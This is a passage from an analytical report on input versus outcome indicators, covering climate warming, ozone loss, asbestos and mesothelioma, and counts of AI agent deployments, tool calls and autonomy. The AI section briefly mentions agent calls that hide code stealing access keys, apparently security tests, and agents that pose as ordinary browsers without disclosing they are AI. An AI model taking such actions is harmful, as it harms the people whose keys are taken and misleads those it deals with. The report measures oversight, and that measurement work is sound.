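This masking is now weakening. International rules on ship fuel cut shipping's sulphur dioxide emissions from 10.4 million tonnes in 2019 to 2.0 million in 2020, and emissions from other sources have fallen too. Forster and colleagues identify the decline in aerosols as the main reason human-caused warming has sped up since the 2000s. Over roughly the same period, growth in CO2 emissions slowed from 1.7% a year to 0.3%, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*. Someone who monitored only CO2 emissions would not have expected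 warming to speed up.

Global temperature also varies naturally. Large volcanic eruptions cool the surface for a year or more, and El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, raises the global average. In 2022 the world was 0.06°C cooler than human influence alone would have made it, and in 2024 it was 0.15°C warmer. That natural swing of 0.21°C in two years equals nearly eight years of human-caused warming at the current rate.

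### How long does a trend take to show?

The time needed to detect a trend depends on its size and on how much temperature varies around it. If the variation is random from one year to the next, the standard error of a trend fitted to n years of data is about σ × √(12 / n³). Here σ is the standard deviation of the natural variation. Suppose detection requires a trend, b, that is twice its standard error. The record then has to be this long:

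n = (48 × σ² / b²)^(1/3)

The table uses a σ of 0.1°C, a round number consistent with the recent swings. The last column accounts for how warm years tend to follow warm years. If the correlation between one year and the next is 0.6, the record has to be about 1.6 times as long.

| Warming per decade | Years needed, random variation | Years needed, correlated variation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03°C (Callendar's estimate) | 38 | 60 |
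| 0.10°C | 17 | 27 |
| 0.20°C | 11 | 17 |
| 0.27°C (current rate) | 9 | 14 |

At Callendar's rate, a monitor who started in 1938 would have had to wait until between 1976 and 1998 to detect the warming. Even then the chance of detection would have been only about 50%, because random variation makes the measured trend smaller than the true one half the time. Detecting a trend also doesn't identify its cause. The record has to be longer still if natural changes last for decades, or if aerosols temporarily cancel the trend, as they partly did in the mid-twentieth century.

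Other outcomes, such as rainfall, are harder to use than temperature. *Detecting the Climatic Effects of Increasing Carbon Dioxide*, a US Department of Energy report from the mid-1980s, warned that any effect of CO2 on global rainfall would be extremely difficult to detect in the near term, partly because measurements over the ocean were so sparse. Forty years later, Forster and colleagues still find little agreement among datasets of rainfall on land. Someone waiting for clear evidence in global rainfall would have waited much longer than someone using temperature.

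### Concentration and energy imbalance

CO2 concentration has a major advantage over emissions data, because it includes CO2 from every source and reflects what the oceans and land have absorbed. Estimates of fossil emissions are accurate to within about 8%, but estimates of land-use emissions only to within about 70%. Even the fossil estimates change, and the 2026 budget raised those for past years by around 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because researchers now think cement reabsorbs less CO2, as Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) explains.

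The concentration of CO2 in the atmosphere reliably measures how much has accumulated, but its growth in a single year can be a poor guide to that year's emissions. It rose by a record 3.7 ppm in 2024 and by only 2.1 ppm in 2025, although emissions were slightly higher in 2025. The difference came mostly from El Niño, which had weakened the land's uptake of CO2.

A fall in fossil emissions can be just as easy to misread. The Global Carbon Project expects them to drop by 0.4% in 2026, mainly because the Iran conflict has reduced oil use. Total CO2 emissions will probably still reach a record 43.3 billion tonnes, because peat fires and forest damage in Southeast Asia have increased. The concentration of CO2 in the atmosphere will rise by about 2.2 ppm, since emissions remain far above what the oceans and land take up.

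Earth's energy imbalance comes later in the causal chain. It measures how fast the planet is gaining heat, whatever the cause, so it would reflect the effect of a decline in aerosols, which CO2 data do not show. It is also less affected than surface temperature by heat moving between the ocean's surface and its depths.

Earth's energy imbalance comes before most of the surface warming it causes, but scientists learned to measure it well only after they had detected that warming. The imbalance is a small difference between two very large flows of energy, and most of the evidence for it comes from temperatures at ocean depths that ships once sampled sparsely. Forster and colleagues estimate that it averaged 0.40 watts per square metre in 1976–1995, with a range that just includes zero, and 1.04 in 2006–2025, with a range of 0.82 to 1.25.

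The imbalance has recently grown faster than expected. Possible explanations include measurement errors, a larger effect from cleaner air, changes in clouds and a climate more sensitive to CO2 than scientists thought. Agencies are retiring the satellites that measure the imbalance, which may make the cause harder to identify.

### Cumulative emissions and warming

Warming from CO2 is nearly proportional to the total CO2 people have emitted. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a best estimate of 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27°C to 0.63°C. At the 2025 rate of emissions, CO2 alone adds about 0.02°C a year.

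The near-proportionality comes from several effects that roughly cancel. Because forcing rises with the logarithm of CO2 concentration, each extra ppm traps less heat than the one before. But the oceans and land absorb a smaller share of emitted CO2 as total emissions grow, and the ocean draws heat away from the surface less effectively.

This relationship makes it possible to calculate a carbon budget, which is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit before warming reaches a chosen limit. For 1.5°C, Forster and colleagues start from average human-caused warming of 1.24°C in 2016–2025 and allow 0.10°C for future warming from other pollutants:

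1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16°C

Dividing by 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes gives about 360 billion tonnes, counted from the middle of the decade. People had emitted 213 billion tonnes of that by the end of 2025, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost account for another 7 billion, which leaves about 140 billion. The published figure, calculated from unrounded numbers, is 130 billion tonnes, or a little over three years of emissions at the 2025 rate.

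The table gives the budgets from the start of 2026, in billions of tonnes, for three different chances of staying below each limit.

| Warming limit | 17% chance | 50% chance | 83% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 340 | 130 | 30 |
| 1.7°C | 930 | 500 | 300 |
| 2.0°C | 1,800 | 1,050 | 690 |

These chances reflect only the uncertainty in how strongly temperature responds to CO2. How much other pollutants are cut could change any of the budgets by around 200 billion tonnes. The Global Carbon Project's figure for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C is 150 billion tonnes, and the difference between 130 and 150 billion is much smaller than these uncertainties.

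The budgets also depend on the temperature record. If past warming were 0.05°C higher than the estimate, the budgets would shrink by about 110 billion tonnes, which is about a tenth of the total for 2°C and nearly all of what remains for 1.5°C. Using an input measure to judge how close a limit is therefore also requires knowing how much warming has already happened.

### If emissions stopped

Human activity had warmed the world by about 1.37°C by 2025, with a likely range of 1.1°C to 1.7°C. The further warming from past emissions depends on what "stopping" means. If the concentration of CO2 stayed at today's level, the surface would keep warming for a long time, because the planet is still gaining heat. But holding it at that level would require people to keep emitting as much CO2 as the oceans and land absorb.

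If CO2 emissions fell to zero, the oceans and land would keep removing CO2 from the air. This would weaken the forcing enough to roughly offset the warming still to come as the ocean slowly responds. The IPCC estimated in its 2021 assessment that the further temperature change over the next several decades would probably be close to zero and less than about 0.3°C in either direction. That uncertainty is large compared with the roughly 0.06°C of further warming from CO2 that the 1.5°C budget allows.

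Ending fossil fuel use would also remove most of the aerosols it produces. Long-lived greenhouse gases alone would have warmed the world by about 1.63°C by 2025, so aerosols and other human influences are masking about 0.26°C of warming. Some of that warming would appear quickly if the air became clean, although falling methane could offset part of it over the following decades.

The committed harm from CO2 is mostly lasting warming rather than a large further rise in temperature. But sea level, which has risen by about 23 centimetres since 1901, would keep rising long after temperature had stabilised, because the deep ocean and the ice sheets respond over centuries.

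### What temperature data added

Fuel and concentration data could show that warming was coming, but only climate observations could test the physics behind that forecast. In an early test, NASA scientists used a model to calculate how much volcanic aerosols should have cooled the planet, and the result agreed fairly well with temperature records, according to NASA Earth Observatory's *Earth is Cooling…No It's Warming*. The agreement mattered because some critics in 1981 claimed that climate models exaggerated such effects by a factor of ten. If they had been right, CO2 would have caused hardly any warming by now.

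Temperature data also help to estimate climate sensitivity, which is the eventual warming from doubled CO2. A doubling produces about 3.9 watts per square metre of forcing. If T is the warming so far, F the forcing and N the energy imbalance, then a rough estimate is:

S = 3.9 × T / (F − N)

The difference F − N is the extra heat the Earth radiates because it has warmed. With the current values of 1.37°C for warming, 3.10 watts for F and 1.12 watts for N, S is 2.7°C. If the forcing is at the bottom of its range, 2.35 watts, S is 4.3°C, and if it is at the top, 3.83 watts, S is 2.0°C. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about aerosols. If they have offset a lot of warming, the climate must be more sensitive to CO2 than the observed warming suggests.

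The calculation is approximate, partly because clouds may respond differently as the pattern of ocean warming changes. Scientists therefore combine it with evidence from ancient climates and studies of clouds. In 1979 an American expert panel put sensitivity at 1.5°C to 4.5°C. By 2021, after four decades of additional evidence, the IPCC's likely range was half as wide, at 2.5°C to 4°C. The newer range leaves out the lowest values in the old one, which would have made delay look safest.

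Observed effects may also persuade people who aren't persuaded by calculations. In 1982, two subcommittees of the US House Science and Technology Committee held a joint hearing on CO2. According to the opening statement, the hearing would examine "some of the first measurable evidence" of CO2's impact on the environment. By then, Keeling had been measuring CO2 itself for more than 20 years.

But persuasive evidence didn't lead to a rapid response. Based on Forster and colleagues' figures, people emitted about 650 billion tonnes of CO2 from 1970 to 1994, enough for about 0.3°C of warming. From 1995, when the IPCC reported a discernible human influence, to 2025, they emitted about 1,160 billion tonnes, enough for about 0.5°C. Most of these emissions came after temperature data had confirmed the warning, so waiting for that data can explain only some of the delay.

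## What can outcome data show that input data cannot?

Outcome data can reveal a driver that nobody suspected, how much harm each unit of it does, and when that amount changes. An input indicator warns of harm only if someone already knows what to count and roughly how dangerous it is. People at least knew what to count for credit, antibiotics and fossil fuels. Scientists identified the driver of ozone depletion before they saw any harm, but badly underestimated the harm. Britain recorded its asbestos imports for decades before anyone connected asbestos with the cancer mesothelioma.

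### A driver identified in advance

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers used in spray cans and refrigerators, partly because they hardly react with anything. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out where they go. Nothing in the lower atmosphere removes them quickly, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that shields the ground from most of that light:

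Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The second reaction frees the chlorine atom again, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules.

Production was a good input indicator because the amount of CFCs in the air roughly matched the total that industry had ever made. The air held about five years' worth of production at the 1972 rate, and Molina and Rowland estimated that the gases would last 40 to 150 years. In the stock model, a stock stops growing when it equals the yearly input multiplied by the average lifetime. Here that is 40 to 150 years' worth of production, so even if production stayed at the 1972 rate, the stock would grow to between 8 and 30 times its level at the time. Molina and Rowland gave a range of 10 to 30.

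### The loss over Antarctica

According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*, British scientists had been measuring ozone in Antarctica since 1957–58, long before anyone suspected that CFCs could damage it. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported that spring ozone there had fallen considerably, although recent models had suggested that total ozone would change little for at least another decade. *On the depletion of Antarctic ozone*, by Solomon, Garcia and colleagues, noted that spring ozone at Halley Bay had fallen by about 30% since the decline began around 1975, and that the decline occurred only in spring.

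The models represented the atmosphere as a single column of air at 30° north, but people often treated the results as global estimates. They also left out reactions on the surfaces of particles. Molina and Rowland wrote in 1974 that their calculations covered only reactions between gases and that almost nothing was known about how chlorine reacts with particles in the stratosphere.

Most chlorine in the stratosphere is in two compounds that don't attack ozone, hydrogen chloride and chlorine nitrate. During the Antarctic winter, the stratosphere gets cold enough for clouds to form, and the two compounds react on the cloud particles:

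HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

When the sun returns in spring, it splits the Cl₂ into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone. The reaction that formed the Cl₂ also locks nitrogen into nitric acid, and without that nitrogen the chlorine can't easily return to its harmless form. Bromine, which comes partly from fire-extinguishing gases called halons, speeds up the loss.

The measurements showed that the forecast was wrong, but not why. Farman and colleagues suspected chlorine, but they proposed a different mechanism from the reaction on cloud particles that Solomon and colleagues suggested a year later. The measurements still ruled out many explanations, because any explanation had to account for a loss that came only in spring and without an apparent change in lower stratospheric winds. It also had to account for ozone falling by about 0.6% a day in September, and there was enough chlorine to do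 that only if nearly all of it was in its active form.

CFC production figures could not have shown any of this because they do not measure the harm per unit of chlorine (k in the stock model). That harm was far higher over Antarctica in spring than at the latitude the models represented.

### Why the Montreal Protocol limits production

Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 (Rowland, *This Week's Citation Classic*, 1987), while researchers were still testing explanations for the Antarctic ozone loss. The treaty limits each country's production and consumption of CFCs and halons, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports.

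Ozone measurements had exposed the error in the forecasts, but they would have been a poor basis for national limits, because nobody can trace ozone loss over Antarctica to a particular country's spray cans. Emissions are also hard to measure, since CFCs leak from millions of products over many years. Production is easier to measure because relatively few factories make CFCs.

The long lifetime of CFCs was another reason to act on inputs. At the lifetimes Molina and Rowland estimated, between 47% and 82% of the stock would still be in the air 30 years after all emissions stopped. They also warned that if anyone observed ozone loss from CFCs, the loss would probably get worse for some time, because the gases take years to rise high enough to break apart.

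The treaty multiplies the quantity of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, which is the amount of ozone a tonne of it destroys relative to a tonne of CFC-11, one of the most common CFCs. A tonne of halon 1301, for instance, counts as ten tonnes of CFC-11. A country that replaced five tonnes of CFC-11 with one tonne of this halon would reduce its total tonnage by 80% but double its weighted total.

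### How doctors found the cause of a rare cancer

Mesothelioma is a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen that usually kills within about a year of the first symptoms. *Diffuse pleural mesothelioma and asbestos exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) described 33 cases found in South Africa in four years. Apart from these, doctors had diagnosed no cases among 10,000 lungs examined in Johannesburg.

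Asbestos was not an obvious cause. The patients included housewives, cattle herders, an insurance agent and an accountant, none of whom was working in an asbestos mine at the time. But the first patient's lungs showed signs of asbestos disease, and ten cases came from a hospital that served a large mining area. Wagner and colleagues investigated where the patients had lived and worked, and found probable exposure to blue asbestos in all but one case. The accountant had lived in a mining district as a child until he was seven.

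*Mesothelioma of pleura and peritoneum following exposure to asbestos* (Newhouse and Thompson, 1965) compared 76 mesothelioma patients from a London hospital with 76 patients who had other diseases. Forty of the mesothelioma patients had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did, compared with nine of the others. Some were women who had washed their husbands' work clothes. Among people with neither kind of exposure, 31% of the mesothelioma patients and 8% of the others had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

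A few dozen cases of mesothelioma stood out because the disease is very rare without asbestos. Asbestos also causes lung cancer, but smoking causes so much more of it that the cases due to asbestos are hard to notice. *Pleural mesothelioma and lung cancer risks in relation to occupational history* (Gilham, Rake and colleagues, 2015) estimated that British men born in 1945 had a 0.86% lifetime risk of mesothelioma, nearly all of it due to asbestos. Their estimated risk of dying from lung cancer was 4.67%, only about a tenth of it due to asbestos. An outcome indicator is therefore much better at revealing an unknown cause when the harm has few others.

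### What import figures showed in 1960

Britain imported 69,300 tonnes of asbestos in 1945 and 171,000 tonnes in 1960, according to Hansard, the official record of Parliament. A regulator in 1960 could have concluded from these figures that many more people were probably breathing asbestos dust. This was already a reason for concern, because Britain had regulated dust in some asbestos jobs since the early 1930s and a 1955 study had found a very high rate of lung cancer among heavily exposed textile workers.

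The regulator could not have learned from the figures that asbestos causes mesothelioma, or which uses were the most dangerous. The 1931 regulations were also a poor guide to which uses were dangerous. Of the 31 patients in Newhouse and Thompson's study who had been exposed at work, only ten had been in jobs that the regulations covered.

The import figures also combined all types of asbestos. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 1973 how much blue asbestos Britain had imported, the government replied that its trade statistics didn't distinguish it from other types (Hansard, 1973). Officials began to list blue asbestos separately in 1974, after imports of it had stopped.

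The type of asbestos turned out to matter more than the total amount. In the table, the figures for imports since the 1950s and for fibres found in the lungs of cancer patients come from Gilham and colleagues. The risks come from Darnton's *Quantitative assessment of mesothelioma and lung cancer risk* (2023). The last column compares the risk of mesothelioma from breathing the same amount of each type.

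| Type of asbestos | Share of imports | Share of fibres in lungs | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 89% | 2% | 1 |
| Brown | 9% | 75% | about 110 |
| Blue | 2% | 18% | about 460 |

White fibres are scarce in the lungs partly because they disappear within months, so the third column understates how much of it people breathed in. The risk from white asbestos is also uncertain, and was about nine times higher in textile factories than in the other workplaces on which the table is based. But even a large error would leave white asbestos far less dangerous than the other types. If every tonne had led to the same exposure, white asbestos would have accounted for about 4% of the mesothelioma risk, despite making up 89% of imports.

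A comparison of Britain with the United States supports this. Since the 1950s the two countries had used similar amounts of white and blue asbestos per person, but Britain had used about five times as much brown asbestos. Among men born around 1945, the British death rate from mesothelioma was about five times the American rate.

A tonne of brown asbestos didn't always cause the same exposure either. *Occupational, domestic and environmental mesothelioma risks in the British population* (Rake, Gilham and colleagues, 2009) suggests that cutting brown asbestos board with power tools was a major cause of the very high risk among British carpenters. To identify that danger, a regulator would have needed to know what people were doing with the material.

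### The 1995 forecast and the deaths that followed

In Newhouse and Thompson's study, deaths came an average of 37.5 years after first exposure. Early studies tend to understate such delays because they can't include deaths that haven't happened yet. So by the time a country has had enough deaths to measure the risk well, many more are already unavoidable.

Peto, Matthews and colleagues (1995), in *Continuing increase in mesothelioma mortality in Britain*, forecast those deaths without using any import data. They treated deaths since 1968 as an index of past exposure and sorted them by age and five-year period of birth. In every group, the death rate had risen with age in much the same way, but some groups had higher rates than others. They could therefore describe each death rate as the product of two numbers:

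death rate = effect of age × effect of birth period

Compared with men born in 1943–48, those born in 1948–53 had 0.79 times the risk and those born in 1953–58 had 0.48 times the risk. If the effect of age stayed the same as in earlier generations, the lifetime risks for the three groups, from oldest to youngest, would be 1.3%, 1.0% and 0.6%. Peto and colleagues forecast the total number of deaths by applying the projected rates to the men still alive each year. They also calculated a much lower forecast, in case better diagnosis had caused much of the recorded increase.

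The table compares these forecasts with a revised one from Hodgson, McElvenny and colleagues' *The expected burden of mesothelioma mortality in Great Britain* (2005) and with official counts from HSE's *Mesothelioma statistics for Great Britain, 2026* (2026).

| Source | Male deaths a year at the peak | Time of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 forecast | 2,700–3,300 | About 2020 |
| 1995 forecast, assuming better diagnosis | 1,300 | About 2010 |
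| 2005 forecast | 1,857 | About 2013 |
| Official count | 2,091 on average | Level through 2011–2020 |

The 1995 forecast was right that deaths would keep rising for at least 15 years, which was the most important thing for a government to know. Recorded male deaths in 1991 were only 861. But the main forecast was too high by at least a quarter, and deaths peaked earlier than predicted. By 2024 male deaths had fallen to 1,771.

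The error came from assuming that the effect of age would be the same for every generation. Men born in the 1940s started work when asbestos use was near its height, and up to age 55 they had a higher death rate than any other generation. But the most dangerous uses were ending, so few of these men had much exposure after age 30, and their death rate later rose less steeply than their fathers' had. HSE now finds the highest rates among men born in 1935–39.

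Hodgson and colleagues replaced the fixed effect of age with a model of exposure. They estimated that risk grows with the time since exposure raised to the power of 2.6, so it is about six times as high after 40 years as after 20. Their forecast was closer but slightly too low. They predicted a peak of 1,950 to 2,450 deaths a year among men and women combined, and the average for 2011–2020 was 2,508.

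Deaths can't show how dangerous recent asbestos exposure has been, because mesothelioma rarely kills within 20 years of first exposure. Researchers can estimate the risk earlier by counting the fibres in people's lungs. Gilham and colleagues found that each 1,000 fibres per gram of dry lung tissue adds about 0.02% to the lifetime risk, so a person with 50,000 fibres per gram has a risk of about 1%. Fibre counts measure the accumulated stock, but researchers needed data on mesothelioma cases to work out the risk from a given count. HSE reports that people born more recently have fewer fibres, which suggests that deaths will continue to fall after 2030.

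### When harm per tonne changes

Britain's asbestos imports peaked in 1973, at 198,100 tonnes. The pattern of deaths implies that harmful exposure peaked in 1967, according to Hodgson and colleagues' preferred version of the model. Between 1967 and 1973, imports rose by 17% while harmful exposure fell. The exact year of peak exposure is uncertain, but another version of the model put it even earlier, in 1962. The end of blue asbestos imports and of some very dusty work, such as in shipbuilding, probably explains much of the difference between imports and harmful exposure.

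Harm per tonne can also rise. Suppose a country uses a material in sealed products, which eventually cause 0.01 deaths per tonne, and in boards that builders cut on site, which cause 0.5 deaths per tonne. Builders then start using more of the boards while other uses decline. The last column shows the same quantities if dust control reduces the harm from cutting boards to 0.1 deaths per tonne.

| | Before | After | After, with dust control |
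|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed products, tonnes | 900 | 600 | 600 |
| Boards cut on site, tonnes | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Total input, tonnes | 1,000 | 800 | 800 |
| Eventual deaths | 59 | 106 | 26 |
| Deaths per 100 tonnes | 5.9 | 13.3 | 3.3 |

Total input falls by 20% in both cases, but deaths rise by 80% without dust control and fall by more than half with it. Someone with only the total would report the same progress in both cases. Separate figures for each use would show the shift towards boards but not the benefit of dust control, which appears only in exposure or outcome data.

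Delay can also make harm rise while input falls, as in the stock model. Male mesothelioma deaths in Britain rose from 114 in 1968 to 467 in 1983 (Jones, Smith and Thomas, 1988, *Mesothelioma in Great Britain in 1968-1983*), while asbestos imports fell by about a third between 1968 and 1979. Most of the men who died had breathed in the fibres decades earlier. To tell whether harm per tonne has changed, a monitor has to compare deaths with the exposure that caused them, not with the current year's imports. The job on a death certificate can also mislead, because officials record a person's last occupation, and the exposure often happened in an earlier one.

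## What do counts of AI deployments and delegated actions measure?

Counts of AI deployments and delegated actions measure how widely people use AI and how much work they hand over to it. A deployment is an AI system that an organisation puts into use or makes available to users. AI agents are AI systems that use tools to take actions, such as running code or sending messages, and a delegated action is one step that an agent takes on someone's behalf. Both counts are input indicators, and they have the same weakness as Britain's asbestos import figures, which combined materials even though some were hundreds of times more dangerous than others. Most published figures count a deployment that drafts emails the same as one that pays invoices, and an action that corrects a typing error the same as one that deletes a database.

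### Organisations, people and products

The broadest counts come from surveys. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of AI statistics, reports that 88% of organisations in a McKinsey survey used AI in at least one business function in 2025, up from 78% in 2024. A company counts as a user whether one marketing team has tried a chatbot or AI answers most of its customers' questions. The figure can also rise by only 12 more percentage points, even if these organisations use ten times as much AI next year.

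The same survey got very different answers about agents. In nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of respondents said their organisation used agents at scale. Even in IT and knowledge management, where agents were most common, about two thirds reported no use at all.

Estimates of how many people use AI depend on the method. A US survey of people aged 18 to 64 found that 53% used generative AI, which produces text, images or code, within three years of its mass-market release. Microsoft's estimate for the United States in the second half of 2025 was 28.3%. Anyone who switched from the first source to the second would record a fall of nearly half, even if nobody had stopped using AI.

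Lists of products have a similar problem, because their length depends on the criteria for inclusion. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) described 30 agents that were publicly available at the end of 2025. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own, change things outside the conversation, handle varied tasks and be usable without programming skills. Either the agent or its developer also had to be prominent. These criteria excluded companies' internal systems and agents built for a single field, such as legal analysis. A directory that Staufer and colleagues consulted lists more than 600 agents. The previous edition of the index had 67 agents, and the count fell by more than half because the criteria became stricter, even though developers were releasing agents faster than ever that year.

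The index is more useful for what it records about each product. It rates autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work and makes the decisions, to level 5, where the agent works alone and the user only observes. It also has eight fields per product for safety information, such as the results of outside testing. Across all products, 135 of the 240 safety fields had no public information.

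| Type of product | Number | Usual autonomy level | Safety fields with no public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat applications with tools | 12 | 1–3 | 44% |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4–5 | 60% |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 3–5 once running | 66% |

An empty field means only that outsiders can't check whether the developer has a safeguard. The chat applications, which people usually supervise most closely, had the fewest empty fields.

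Autonomy also varies within a product. In the same window, ChatGPT can answer a question, which is level 1, or carry out a task on a website, which can be level 4. The number of ChatGPT users therefore doesn't show how many delegate actions.

Suppose a company has a drafting assistant for 5,000 employees and an agent that pays 2,000 customer refunds a day, averaging $50 each. A deployment count treats the two systems equally, and a user count makes the drafting assistant look far more important. But employees can correct a bad draft before they send it, while a fault that made the agent pay every refund twice would cost the company $100,000 a day until someone noticed.

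The businesses that agents deal with often can't count the agents' actions either. Six of the 30 products identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and 21 have no documented practice of telling people by default that they are dealing with AI.

### Tools that agents can use

Counting the tools available to agents gives a better idea of what they can do. Merlin Stein, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, analysed 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026 in *How are AI agents used?* (2026). All of them use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the most common open standard for connecting agents to other software. Developers publish small programs called MCP servers, each offering one or more tools for tasks such as reading a calendar or sending cryptocurrency.

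Stein searched GitHub, where programmers share code, and Smithery, a directory of MCP servers, and found 73,338 candidate servers. After he removed duplicates, entries that no user had starred and anything without clearly described tools, 19,388 remained. A language model then sorted their tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or a bank balance. Fourteen specialists each classified 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

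To estimate use, Stein collected monthly downloads from two public software registries. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads to 65% in 16 months. *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the study, gives the starting share as 24%, which hardly changes the result. Total monthly downloads grew from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, so downloads of action tools grew even faster. Only 36% of the tools published were action tools, so counting tools instead of downloads would have given a different impression.

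Downloads are only a rough measure of use because they count installations. A company that sets up a new virtual machine for every job may download the same server hundreds of times, while another installs it once and makes thousands of calls. Stein also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. If a browser server has 15 tools for clicking and typing and 5 for reading pages, every installation adds three times as much to the action count as to the perception count, even if the agent only reads. Only 3,854 of the servers, about a fifth, had download figures.

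Public repositories also leave out the tools that companies build for themselves, many remote servers and the connectors built into chatbots. Stein therefore considers the results a lower bound on what agents can do. The gaps will probably grow. General-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser, rose from 41% to 50% of downloads, and a download doesn't show what an agent will do with the tool. The share of new servers with signs of AI assistance also rose, from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026, and this method can't detect tools that agents write as they need them and never publish.

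Still, public tools can be an early sign of a new kind of delegation. Someone published an unofficial Google Calendar server in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added a calendar tool to its Claude chatbot and eight months before OpenAI added one to ChatGPT. That is only one example, and Stein doesn't report how often a published tool wasn't widely adopted. The number of servers that can make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. That increase is a good reason for a financial regulator to ask payment companies what agents are doing, but it doesn't show how much money agents have moved.

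### Nearly a million tool calls

Some delegated actions are publicly visible. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, accounted for 4.5% of public commits (saved sets of code changes) on GitHub, or 2.6 million a week, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Most other actions are visible only to the people who use the agents and the companies that run them.

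The most detailed figures so far come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). It covers a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, or requests by an agent to use a tool, from the service that lets other businesses build products on Claude. Anthropic had Claude classify each call from its context. By these classifications, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as limited permissions. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73%, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

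The 73% estimate for human involvement is probably too high. In a sample that Anthropic's staff checked, Claude was nearly always right when it found no human involvement, but it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, a conversation may include a person's message only because the agent is moderating that message. The estimate also misses some human involvement, because a customer's employees may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't observe them.

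Humans were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls for the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

The 0.8% share amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions in the sample. If agents made ten times as many calls of every kind, the number of irreversible actions would grow tenfold, but the share would stay at 0.8%. Anthropic also had Claude score risk and autonomy from 1 to 10 and averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4 for risk. Hiding code that steals access keys scored 6.0, one of the highest risk scores, although Anthropic believes many of these calls were security tests. Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades that Claude ordered took place.

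Anthropic can't reliably link these calls into sessions, so Claude had to judge each one without seeing what the agent did next. An agent might read a list of customers in one call and post it on a public website in another, and the first call would look routine. Sampling by call also gives more weight to long tasks. A programming agent that makes 500 small edits counts 500 times as much as an agent that makes one large payment. This may partly explain why software engineering made up nearly half the sample. The study covers only one company's models, and other developers' customers may use agents differently.

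Researchers can add up antibiotic use in standard daily doses, but tool calls have no standard size. One call can correct a comma, and another can run a program that changes thousands of files. The unit of analysis can also change the conclusion. Benzinga's *Anthropic's Claude Study Reveals Surprising Shift in How Humans Work With AI* (2026) reports on a later study of about 250,000 Claude conversations, more than half of which involved people delegating consequential tasks. This is consistent with the 0.8% figure, because someone can rely on AI for an important decision without any tool call being irreversible.

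### How long agents work alone

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code. It measured how long each turn lasted, from when Claude started working until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median turn took about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for months, so anyone monitoring only the median would have missed the growth in the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes.

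The increase was steady, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic infers that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, along with better models. Duration is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model finishes the same work in less time.

Users also supervised Claude differently as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around 10 times. Anthropic attributes this to a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong.

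That is plausible, and it means neither figure is a good measure of supervision by itself, because rising auto-approval suggests that people are paying less attention and rising interruptions suggest that they are paying more. Other possible explanations are that experienced users take on harder tasks that need more correction, and that people who go on to complete 750 sessions were more trusting from the start.

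Capability tests measure something different. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing a task that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic contrasts this with its own 99.9th percentile of about 42 minutes, and concludes that people give models less independence than the models can handle. The two numbers alone can't support that conclusion, because METR's is the time a person would need and Anthropic's is the time the model spent. A model might take 20 minutes to finish a task that would take a person five hours.

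Anthropic's records of how its own staff used Claude Code are better evidence. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Employees could delegate more and still get better results.

Capabilities have risen a lot since then. By June 2026, METR had put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the longest its tests could measure, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. In November, METR's researchers found that abilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). These tests show roughly how much people could delegate, while usage data show how much they do. When people delegate much less than they could, delegation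 can grow quickly without any new model if users or developers change a setting.

### When the users or the software change

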